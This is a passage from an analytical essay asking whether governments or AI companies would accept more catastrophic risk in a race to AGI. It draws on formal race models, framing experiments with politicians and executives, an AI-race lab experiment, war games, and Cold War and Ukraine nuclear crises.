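Fear of defeat more than triples the governments' hurdle, but it stays below the companies' hurdle because governments still count much more of the disaster's harm. The governments' hurdle rises above the companies' only when a lead also becomes more decisive. In Gan's model, a hurdle of 5.0% corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 53%, while one of 3.0% would correspond to a little over 33%. A government that gave no weight to its citizens' deaths would lose the advantage of counting more of the harm.

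Patience matters much less in this model than in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, which relied on the claim that governments are more patient than companies. Reducing the discount rate to zero would lower the companies' hurdle only from 5.0% to 4.5%, because nearly all of the hurdle comes from the contest. Patience can help more in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangers that build up later in a race.

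*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that competitors accept more shared danger when a small lead does more to decide who wins. Each player in the model chooses how tightly to restrict a technology that will destroy all of them if its power passes an unknown threshold. Looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger and improve that player's chance of winning. If two players value winning at a ninth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and a 1% advantage in strength multiplies a player's odds of winning by only 1.01, the equilibrium condition implies that they stop once loosening the restrictions by another 1% would cut everyone's chance of survival by about 0.03%. If the same advantage multiplies the odds by 2.7, they continue until that cut reaches about 2.6%. When a small advantage is decisive enough, they drop all restrictions, however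 little they value winning.

*Information Hazards in AI Races* likewise finds that more decisive races are at least as dangerous under most assumptions. Much of the case for expecting states to take more risk than companies therefore depends on whether a country slightly ahead in AI could dominate the others. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner could achieve complete domination. If it couldn't, governments would have less to gain from a small lead and less to fear from a rival's. The paper also argues that racing wastes some safety research. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are of little use to a developer that has too much to lose by stopping.

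Two of Polborn's other results are discouraging for a race between two governments. All players end up with equally loose restrictions, and how loose depends only on the player that values winning most. A cautious government would therefore match a reckless rival, because if it held back it would lose the contest without making anyone safer. He also finds that when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, recklessness is generally worst with exactly two competitors, because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to decide who wins when there are more.

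Gan finds the opposite, with the probability of catastrophe rising from 53% for two labs to 75% for three and 81% for four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, also find that more firms mean more risk. In Polborn's 2025 model, the danger depends only on the least restricted project, so another project adds no danger unless it is more reckless than the rest. In Gan's, each lab's speed adds to the danger, and each lab takes into account a smaller share of that danger as the number of labs grows. Merging several companies into one national project on each side would therefore reduce the risk if danger accumulates across projects, but could increase it if a single reckless project is enough to cause the disaster.

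## Experiments and simulated crises

In the formal models, a decision-maker accepts more risk when giving way leads to a worse outcome. Psychologists have found that people may also accept more risk when the outcomes stay the same but look like losses. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built prospect theory around this finding. In their theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they already have, and gamble more readily to avoid a loss than to obtain a gain. If leaders do the same, presidents and chief executives may take larger risks when they feel they are losing.

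### The loss frame

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from 1981, concerns a disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose to save the 200. A second group chooses between the same two programmes, described by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people will certainly die. Under the second, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. Most of this group choose the gamble. Counting deaths creates a loss frame, in which both programmes look like losses compared with everyone living.

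Prospect theory explains the switch partly by diminishing sensitivity. Going from 0 to 200 deaths feels worse than going from 400 to 600. The table uses the square root of the number of lives as a simple approximation of this effect.

| | Counting lives saved | Counting deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the certain programme | √200 = 14.1 | −√400 = −20.0 |
| Value of the gamble | ⅓ × √600 = 8.2 | −⅔ × √600 = −16.3 |
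| Critical risk | 42% | 82% |

The critical risk is the highest chance of losing all 600 people at which someone would still gamble. It nearly doubles between the two columns, although the outcomes are identical. A person who valued every life equally would accept a risk of up to 67% in both. The square root makes the effect look large. With the straighter curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the two figures would be about 62% and 70%, without accounting for how people misjudge probabilities.

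A government about to lose territory and a company losing customers can both be in a loss frame, so prospect theory doesn't by itself predict whether states or companies will take more risk. *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making* (Vieider and Vis, 2019) cautions that researchers often fit the theory to political decisions after the fact. A historian who already knows that a leader gambled can usually find a reference point from which the leader was losing.

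Laboratory evidence for the effect is mixed. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* reports that most subjects, who each made 100 choices between lotteries, looked at the net amount they would be paid, even when the experimenters presented part of it as a loss. In *Reflecting on reflection*, Oliver (2021) reports that his earlier tests gave only qualified support for the effect with money but strong support with years of life. Crises that threaten lives may therefore produce the effect more reliably than commercial losses do, but experiments on medical treatment cannot establish that for a head of government.

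### Politicians and executives

Most experiments of this kind use students or members of the public, who might decide differently from people in high office. For *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) therefore gave the disease problem to 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Each politician, and each of 1,557 citizens in a comparison group, saw only one version. The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* report the share who chose the gamble.

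| | Gain frame | Loss frame | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of parliament | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| Citizens | 36% | 71% | 35 points |

The framing effect influenced the politicians despite their political experience. They also seemed somewhat more willing to gamble than citizens in both frames. Averaged over the two, 63% of politicians gambled, against 54% of citizens, but the margin of error for the politicians runs from 53% to 71%, so the real difference could be close to zero.

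Studies of other samples found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. Sheffer and Loewen, in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, found that framing also changed the risk preferences of 440 local politicians in the United States. Linde and Vis (2016), in *Do politicians take risks like the rest of us?*, found that Dutch members of parliament departed from expected-utility calculations as prospect theory predicts, though somewhat less than other people did. In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, politicians were less cautious than students about gains and less inclined to gamble over losses. *In a league of their own* found little evidence that Dutch local politicians decide differently from students.

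Linde and Vis also found that the politicians' reference point depended more on votes than on policy. A leader who is losing support at home may therefore be in a loss frame even when the country is secure. This resembles gambling for resurrection, in which a leader who expects to lose office keeps fighting, but here the sense of loss makes the gamble attractive even if it does not improve the leader's chance of staying in power.

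Sheffer and colleagues tested persistence after failure more directly. They asked politicians whether to put another $100 million into a government loan programme that had lost money, and 84% said yes, compared with 71% of citizens. They interpret this as a stronger tendency among politicians to keep spending because of past losses. However, officials in the scenario forecast that the extra money would be repaid in full and would also recover the earlier losses, so saying yes was reasonable for anyone who believed the forecast. If past losses had driven the politicians' answers, support should have been higher after a larger loss, but it was no higher when the earlier loss was $200 million than when it was $50 million.

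The same project offers a small test of the claim that governments are more patient than companies. Politicians and citizens required almost the same return for waiting two years, so the politicians were no more patient than the people who elected them. However, the experiment included no executives, and a government's institutions could still make it more patient than its members.

Evidence on executives comes mainly from one survey, *Managerial Attitudes and Corporate Actions* (Graham, Harvey and Puri, 2013), which gave psychological tests to chief executives and chief financial officers. It found that chief executives were much more tolerant of risk than ordinary people of similar age, and that companies with more risk-tolerant chief executives made more acquisitions. Because the survey covered a single point in time, it cannot show whether bold executives cause companies to expand or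 are hired by companies that are already expanding. Either way, the people who run fast-growing companies are probably bolder than average.

Chief executives are also more optimistic. The Fuqua School of Business reported in its summary of the survey, *CEOs Are More Optimistic, More Open To Risk*, that 80% of American chief executives were "very optimistic", compared with 65% of chief financial officers. Optimism lowers a person's estimate of the chance of disaster, while risk tolerance raises the chance they will accept. A chief executive who puts the chance of disaster at 5% when it is 15% may have the same critical risk as a cautious colleague and still make the more dangerous decision.

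The closest comparison between politics and business is a late-2011 survey of members of the German Bundestag, reported in *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population* (Heß, von Scheve and colleagues, 2013). They reported a greater appetite for risk than the general population, and even than the self-employed. This slightly favours the view that states attract bolder decision-makers, but most self-employed people run nothing like an AI company, and people can call themselves risk-takers without taking any risk. Graham and colleagues compared their executives with the public rather than with politicians, so their results can't be combined with the German ones to rank the two professions.

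### A race between two imaginary AI companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave when going faster is more dangerous. They paired participants online and told each to represent a company competing with another for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

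Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. At the end, the player with more steps won 100 points, and tied players received 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose every point from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

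The table shows a player's average earnings over nine rounds against a rival who always chooses Unsafe.

| Player's choices | Result | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Unsafe | Tie | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe once, then Unsafe | Defeat | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Always Safe | Defeat | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Against such a rival, a player does best to be equally reckless when the risk is 10% or 60%, and to lose on purpose when it is 90%. A tie without a setback is worth 68 points, losing on purpose is worth 16.6, and a setback is worth nothing, so the critical risk is (68 − 16.6) / 68, or about 76%. It is this high because a setback is only a little worse for the player than defeat. The companies in Gan's model had a critical risk of 75% for much the same reason.

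Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 participants. They registered two main hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose it 56% of the time. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk to predict Unsafe play, and measured it by offering a choice of six gambles, from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Players who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

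The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that the early results did not match their original model. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests that people respond to risk when the difference is large enough. One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the group averages contradict it. The result is uncertain because the 10% group played later and 69% of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The differences between groups were no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

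After their hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. The coefficient is about 0.6 in both of their full regressions. For a player who had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The type of regression they had preregistered allows some pairs to be generally more reckless than others. There, the coefficient falls to 0.28, just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.057), so some of the apparent imitation may reflect differences between pairs.

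The title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development has much weaker support. In both full regressions, players who were further behind chose Unsafe more often, but the association was statistically significant in only one (p = 0.048, against p = 0.113 in the other). It also applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimates suggest that the player was more likely to choose Unsafe again if ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these analyses were exploratory and do not isolate cause and effect.

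The scoring rules could also explain why a player who is behind chooses Unsafe. Only players who win or tie can suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up risks nothing by choosing Unsafe and earns an extra 1.4 points a round whatever the opponent does. A player who understood the rules would therefore choose Unsafe even without feeling fear.

Older experiments on contests support the general idea better. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's review of them, people often take more risk when they have little chance of winning or when the winner takes a larger share of the rewards, though the effect varies with the rules and the participants. Both conditions could arise between armies as easily as between companies.

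The AI race experiment provides little evidence about catastrophe because a setback took points only from the player who had been reckless. The experiment therefore left out the hazard externality, and players had no reason to slow down to protect anyone else. They also had no reason to agree to slow down together, since two Unsafe players earned more in every round than two Safe ones. The results would be more relevant to AI policy if one player's setback could wipe out both players' earnings.

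Every player represented a company, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have taken more risk on behalf of a country. Researchers could test this at little expense by keeping the payoffs the same and telling half of the pairs that they were companies competing for a market and the other half that they were governments facing a military enemy. If the governments chose Unsafe more often, the military setting would be responsible. None of the experiments on politicians, executives or AI races made that comparison.

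### War games and AI race exercises

Governments have long used war games to rehearse crises, and senior officials played in some Cold War games. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) studies the declassified records of American games that included possible nuclear war. The players were reluctant to launch nuclear weapons because they feared retaliation, worried about their reputations and sometimes thought conventional weapons would work better.

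This restraint matches what happened outside the games. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, writes that American leaders have almost always chosen not to use nuclear weapons, with President Truman in 1945 as the exception. But Schelling's account of brinkmanship rests on the difference between refusing to launch and refusing to risk a launch. A player could consistently refuse to use nuclear weapons while ordering alerts and blockades that, in a real crisis, might lead to their accidental use. Pauly's evidence suggests that American elites were reluctant to start a nuclear war deliberately, but it doesn't show how high a chance of accidental war they would have accepted.

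The reasons for restraint also apply only partly to AI companies. A company that releases an unsafe model might lose its reputation, but it doesn't have to fear that a competitor will retaliate by releasing another. Officials who thought conventional weapons would work better had a less dangerous way to get what they wanted, while a company that believes it will lose its lead by running safety tests sees no such alternative.

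A game's result can depend heavily on who plays and how the game is designed. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes political and military games at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. RAND's mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while its social scientists showed restraint. A single game is therefore poor evidence of how cautious or reckless states or companies are.

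In the Intelligence Rising exercises, players act as AI companies and governments competing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri, 2025) draws on these exercises. Such a game can show interactions that a two-player experiment leaves out, such as a government pushing its own companies to go faster or taking control of them. It is less suited to measuring which side accepts more risk, because governments and companies in the game have different powers and goals. If the government players took bigger gambles, it might be because the game gave them more dangerous options.

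### What small stakes and role-play cannot show

The participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed payment of £2, and the prize for winning the race was worth £2. Larger payments would help, but the relative values of the outcomes were also unrealistic. For a player facing a rival who always chose Unsafe, the loss from a setback was only about a third as large as the gain from a successful tie, both measured against deliberate defeat. In the starting example for critical risk, the loss was nine times as large as the gain. Someone who accepted a 60% chance of a setback in the experiment might refuse a 1% chance of nuclear war.

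Researchers could bring the stakes closer to their real proportions by giving players money at the start and taking nearly all of it away after a disaster. But subjects who recognize that the loss is only a matter of framing may treat the money as something they never had. No ethical experiment can include a disaster that its participants dread, let alone one that would kill people who aren't taking part.

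Role-play by officials solves part of this problem, because the players know the subject and may one day face the decision. But they also know that nobody will die, and it is hard to say which way this distorts their behaviour. A player may gamble freely because the victims are imaginary, or may act more cautiously than in office because colleagues are watching and his real country is not about to lose a war. Pauly's players worried about their reputations, and people can feel that worry almost as much in a game as in a crisis. Fear of defeat is much harder to reproduce, and it is the motive that would make states accept more risk than companies.

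## Nuclear crises and alerts

Officials in real nuclear crises feared defeat and endangered real people. Historians have since uncovered dangers in these crises that the leaders did not know about. Those dangers count towards the actual risk but not the risk the leaders accepted.

### Cuba, October 1962

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. A month earlier he had said publicly that he would not allow it. He and a secret group of advisers, the ExComm, spent six days choosing a response. They could tolerate the missiles, approach the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev privately, blockade the island, bomb the sites or invade.

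According to Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, Kennedy, his defence secretary Robert McNamara and his national security adviser McGeorge Bundy all agreed that tolerating the Soviet missiles in Cuba would hardly have changed the military balance. The United States had about 177 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union probably had between 20 and 44. McNamara at first saw the deployment as a domestic political threat to the administration. Kennedy worried about his earlier promise not to accept such missiles. He remarked on the first day of the crisis that he should have said a month earlier that he didn't care, but that doing nothing now would increase the risks. Several advisers expected Khrushchev to move against West Berlin next.

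Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, wrote to Kennedy on 18 October urging him to try secret diplomacy first, since he could still use force if it failed. Nobody in the ExComm pushed hard for this, which Bernstein finds hard to explain. Kennedy therefore ran a risk that he could at least have postponed, although Soviet crews would have used the delay to finish the missile sites.

General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, wanted to bomb Cuba. According to Time, he assured Kennedy that the Soviet Union would not respond to an attack, and predicted that a blockade would "lead right into war". LeMay disagreed with Kennedy about which action was riskier and may not have been willing to accept more risk than Kennedy was, so his advice is weak evidence that his critical risk was high.

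Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October, calling it a quarantine. Two days later the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and intercontinental missiles, went to DEFCON 2. This is the American military readiness level just below the one for imminent nuclear war. The order went out over an open channel. Bernstein counts this among the most dangerous errors of the crisis, because Soviet listeners could have taken it as preparation for a first strike, and neither Kennedy nor his closest associates had control over it.

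### What risk did Kennedy think he was running?

The best-known figure comes from Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, who wrote in a 1965 biography that the president had put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) explains that Kennedy told Sorensen this soon after the crisis and was describing what he had believed during it. Bundy's 1988 estimate was up to 1 in 100. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) shows that other participants disagreed just as widely. The table adds Hellman's own estimate and one by the Pentagon official Paul Nitze, which Daniel Ellsberg cites in *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

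| Person | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 33% to 50% | The Soviet Union goes to war |
| Nitze | 10% | Nuclear war |
| Bundy | Up to 1% | Nuclear war |
| Douglas Dillon, treasury secretary | No real risk | A nuclear exchange |
| Hellman, in 2022 | More than 10% | Full-scale nuclear war from a crisis of this kind |

Many writers now give Kennedy's odds as the odds of nuclear war, and the Harvard Gazette (2007) attributed them to historians judging with hindsight rather than to Kennedy. If he meant the odds of any war with the Soviet Union, his disagreement with Bundy shrinks only a little. The two estimates agree only if such a war had at most a 2–3% chance of turning nuclear, which seems very optimistic for a war between two nuclear powers.

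If Kennedy did mean nuclear war, his odds are hard to reconcile with his conduct. Someone who accepts a one-in-three chance of disaster, and believes that giving way carries no such risk, must think disaster is at most twice as bad as success is good. A president with those values would not have offered concessions to avoid an invasion, as Kennedy did at the end of the crisis. He may have believed that giving way was dangerous too, which fits his remark on the first day. In that case, the attributable risk of his decision was smaller than the total he gave Sorensen. He may also have exaggerated the odds afterwards. Hellman warns that participants sometimes had reasons to overstate the danger and sometimes to understate it.

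Bundy explained his lower figure in the Los Angeles Times article *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*, saying he thought the risk fairly small because both leaders were painfully aware of what a nuclear exchange would do. Their awareness, like the restraint of the players in Pauly's war games, is little evidence about the risk of accidents. Bernstein found that the ExComm hardly discussed accidents and generally assumed that organizations would carry out orders as intended.

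The accepted risk of nuclear war was therefore somewhere between almost zero and one half, depending on which participant one believes and what Kennedy meant. Ellsberg thought the leaders did not believe they were running a significant risk. The evidence fits his view at least as well as it fits the view that Kennedy knowingly accepted an even chance of nuclear war.

### What Washington did not know

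Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). They included about 100 tactical weapons for battlefield use. Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* notes that the local Soviet commander could have launched these without codes or further commands from Moscow, though Moscow had forbidden him to do so without permission. The United States planned an air strike and an invasion for the third week of the crisis, an operation far more dangerous than the advisers who favoured invading realized.

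At sea, the US Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface by dropping practice depth charges as signals. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed this procedure, but they didn't know that each of the four submarines carried a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022) has reconstructed events aboard one of them, B-59, on 27 October. When it surfaced that night to charge its batteries, American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired their cannon nearby. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signaller and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking and calmed Savitsky, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

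Some of this is uncertain. The crew members who described the order to prepare the torpedo were not on the conning tower to see the exchange. Arkhipov was there, but in his only known public account he avoided discussing nuclear weapons or his own role. The popular version, in which he outvoted two officers who wanted to fire, goes beyond this evidence.

On the same day, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and US fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to help it. McNamara said long afterwards that the world had come within a hair's breadth of nuclear war "without realizing it" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012). Hellman thinks the submarines alone justify his estimate of more than 10%. Scouras is more cautious, and thinks the close calls could support either Kennedy's figure or Bundy's, depending on how one interprets them. He adds that both men could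 have imagined such incidents and already allowed for them in their estimates.

### How both sides gave way

On 27 October, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He offered a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles. Only about half of the president's top advisers knew of the Jupiter trade, and it stayed secret for about 25 years. When the Soviet side put the trade in a letter, Robert Kennedy handed the letter back, saying such a document could do irreparable harm to his political career.

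Kennedy was prepared to propose the same trade publicly through the United Nations if the crisis went on, according to Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, revealed the plan in 1987. Michael Dobbs, who wrote a history of the crisis, told Connecticut Public's *On The Brink* (2008) that by the end the two leaders were "pretty much on the same side".

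Keeping the trade secret made giving way less painful for Kennedy, which lowered his critical risk. Khrushchev had to retreat in public. His colleagues removed him two years later, and their charges included adventurism in Cuba. The secrecy also sustained a false story that the United States had won through toughness, and Blanton and Bernstein both suspect that this story influenced the later war in Vietnam. Lyndon Johnson, who became president after Kennedy's death, never knew about the trade.

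### The secret alert of October 1969

President Richard Nixon planned to bomb and mine North Vietnam in early November 1969 unless it made concessions. Large antiwar protests were due in October and November, and his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, doubted that an attack would be decisive. Nixon called off the attack and ordered a secret worldwide nuclear alert instead (Burr and Kimball 2015). He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted Soviet leaders to think Nixon was capable of anything, so that they would pressure North Vietnam.

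The alert ran from 13 to 30 October. The air force grounded bombers so that more would be ready to take off, and the navy moved carriers and missile submarines and shadowed a Soviet merchant ship bound for North Vietnam. In the last four days, B-52s flew with nuclear weapons aboard. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States had ended such flights in 1968, the day after a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed in Greenland.

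A nuclear command exercise was due at the same time as the alert, and a Defense Intelligence Agency official warned that its messages about using nuclear weapons, together with the real military movements, "could cause a hazardous situation". Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so the Pentagon confined the exercise to officials in Washington. Nixon and Kissinger seem to have thought the remaining risk low, but Burr and Kimball report no estimate by either man.

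Moscow displayed no concern about the 1969 nuclear alert and may not have noticed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*. State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not definitively explain its purpose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judged the alert both ineffective and dangerous.

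### The DEFCON 3 alert of October 1973

The next American alert began on the night of 24 October 1973, near the end of a war that began when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli forces had surrounded an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed to Nixon that their two countries send troops, and wrote that the Soviet Union might otherwise have to consider acting alone. American intelligence also knew that Soviet airborne divisions were on alert.

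Kissinger, by then also secretary of state, met in the White House with the defence secretary, the CIA director and a few others, and before midnight they raised US forces worldwide to DEFCON 3. Nixon, deep in the Watergate scandal, was not at the meeting. The officials feared that Soviet troops would arrive in Egypt and that Soviet leaders thought the president too weak to resist. In his memoir *Years of Upheaval* (1982), Kissinger wrote that the officials were determined to stop a Soviet deployment, by force if necessary.

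None of them is known to have estimated the danger numerically, and their public statements are a poor guide to it. Kissinger, who had a reason to calm people, told reporters the next day that the two countries were not in a confrontation. A day later Nixon called it the most difficult crisis since the Cuban missile crisis, but he had a reason to seem indispensable.

Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who took notes at the Politburo's meetings, later wrote that the alert puzzled its members. Some wanted to mobilize in response, but Brezhnev decided to ignore the alert. The crisis eased on 25 October, when the United Nations agreed to send a peacekeeping force without American or Soviet troops. Hellman lists this alert and the one in 1969 among the dangerous moments of the Cold War, but he and the experts he consulted thought neither was as risky as the Cuban missile crisis.

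### How an alert raises the risk

An alert puts more weapons in motion, shortens the steps before launch and gives tired people unfamiliar tasks. The political scientist Scott Sagan showed in *The Limits of Safety* how small faults can combine during an alert. On 25 October 1962 a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong alarm, and the pilots of nuclear-armed fighters ran to their aircraft believing that war had started. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

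During the 1973 alert, mechanics repairing an alarm at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan accidentally set off the alarm for the entire base. B-52 crews had started their engines before the duty officer recalled them. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation lists eleven dangerous incidents connected with the Cuban missile crisis and attributes some of them to measures meant to improve readiness.

Crises also make false warnings more convincing. As an invented example, suppose a radar gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000 and detects 90% of real attacks. If its operators think the chance of an attack in a given hour is one in 100,000, an alarm should leave them only about 8% sure that it is real. If a crisis raises their estimate to one in 1,000, an alarm from the same radar should leave them 90% sure, even if it is false. An alert by the other side can raise their estimate in this way.

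Leaders can also get a different alert from the one they ordered. Sagan (1985), in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management*, studied American alerts in 1960, 1962 and 1973. In 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, wanted to improve readiness quietly but got a worldwide alert that reached the newspapers. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* found that in 1969 some officers resisted or ignored the president's orders, while others carried them out more vigorously than he intended.

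An alert works as pressure only if the opponent notices it, and an opponent who notices it can misread it. In 1969 the Pentagon asked for actions that would be "discernible to the Soviets" without being threatening, which is very hard to achieve. Soviet practice may have made it harder. The Soviet Union did not keep bombers on airborne or ground alert, and its early missiles were kept without their warheads, according to Podvig (2025). These forces needed time to get ready, so their commanders would have had good reason to react early to signs of an American attack.

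In Schelling's theory, an alert puts pressure on an opponent because it creates a risk of unintended war. Sagan's evidence suggests that leaders had little idea how much risk they were creating. Kennedy could order a blockade and decide how far from Cuba to place it, but he could not set the chance that a submarine captain would mistake a searchlight for an attack.

### Ukraine, autumn 2022

In the autumn of 2022 Vladimir Putin faced defeat in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces had broken through in the north-east and were closing in on the southern city of Kherson, where up to 30,000 Russian soldiers had a wide river behind them. Bob Woodward reported in *War* (2024) that American intelligence put the chance of Putin using a tactical nuclear weapon at 50% if Ukraine surrounded those troops, up from 5% and then 10% earlier in the war. David Sanger of the *New York Times* had already reported that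 the CIA warned of the same 50% chance if Ukraine broke the Russian lines and seemed about to retake Crimea.

Both reports give the chance of nuclear use if such a collapse occurred. If the collapse itself had a one-in-five chance, the overall chance of nuclear use was about 10%. The estimate also covers the use of a single tactical weapon, which could have led to nuclear war but would not itself have been a catastrophe on that scale. Hellman cites Sagan as saying he would advocate conventional American strikes on Russian forces if Putin used such a weapon.

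There are good reasons to doubt the figure. It was an American guess about Putin's choice and does not measure the risk of a wider war that he believed he would be running. It rested partly on intercepted conversations among Russian commanders about when they might use a nuclear weapon, and Putin reportedly took no part in them. American officials said at the time that they saw no sign of Russia preparing its nuclear weapons. Putin also gained from Western fear, which made some governments slower to send arms to Ukraine.

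In November Putin's army withdrew from Kherson, the capital of a province he had declared part of Russia six weeks earlier, and he did not use a nuclear weapon. This shows that he preferred a humiliating loss of territory to nuclear escalation when he had both options. It doesn't refute the estimate, which depended on a collapse that the orderly withdrawal prevented.

### Did fear of defeat make leaders bolder?

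If fear of defeat makes leaders accept more risk, those with the most to lose should make the boldest decisions. The Cuban leader Fidel Castro fits this prediction best. In October 1962 he expected an American invasion that would destroy his government, and he urged Khrushchev to respond to an invasion by striking the United States first with nuclear weapons. The resulting war would probably have destroyed Cuba too. But Castro did not control the missiles, and urging Khrushchev to launch them was easier than ordering the launch himself would have been.

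Khrushchev had some of the motives of a declining power when he sent missiles to Cuba, because the Soviet Union was far behind the United States in intercontinental missiles and the gap was growing. He also wanted to protect Castro and respond to the American missiles in Turkey, and historians still disagree about which motive mattered most. He backed down within a week once the danger became clear.

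The American alerts fit poorly with the idea that states accept more nuclear risk when they have more to lose. Defeat would have damaged Kennedy's prestige, and in 1973 it would have reduced American influence in the Middle East. In 1969, Nixon and Kissinger already doubted that South Vietnam could survive for long, and mainly wanted better terms and a delay before its fall. They had the least to gain of the three, but still put nuclear weapons in the air, probably because the alert looked cheap, secret and fairly safe.

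None of the nuclear-armed leaders in these crises faced conquest. Each could retreat without losing their country, and when the danger grew they retreated or compromised. The cases therefore support only the claim that leaders will run some risk of nuclear war for days to avoid humiliation. They can't show how much risk a nuclear-armed government would accept if it expected to be destroyed.

This record also has a survivorship problem, because every crisis in it ended without nuclear war. A peaceful end to the Cuban crisis had a 99% chance if Bundy was right, and a 50% to 67% chance if Kennedy's odds referred to nuclear war and were right. The peaceful ending therefore favours Bundy's estimate by a factor of two at most. A longer period of peace is stronger evidence. Hellman calculates that if the risk of a major nuclear war had been 10% a year, the chance of sixty years without one would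 have been only one in 400. At 1% a year, the chance would have been about 55%, so the peace since 1962 does not rule out a 1% annual risk.

Scouras argues that people would survive even a full nuclear war, so historians could in principle have studied crises that ended in one. No crisis has ended that way, which makes the leaders look more prudent than they may have been. Kennedy and Khrushchev would have very different reputations if Savitsky had got down the stairway on B-59, even though their own decisions would have been the same.

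## Decisions in total war: Japan in 1941 and the Trinity test in 1945

Japan's leaders in 1941 believed they could not retreat without losing their country, whereas every nuclear-armed leader in the Cold War crises could. They attacked the United States although several doubted Japan could win a long war, so their decision comes closer than any nuclear crisis to showing what risk a government accepts when it expects ruin. They risked national defeat. A year later, American physicists who feared a German victory had to consider a far larger disaster, the end of all life on Earth.

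### The oil embargo and the conferences

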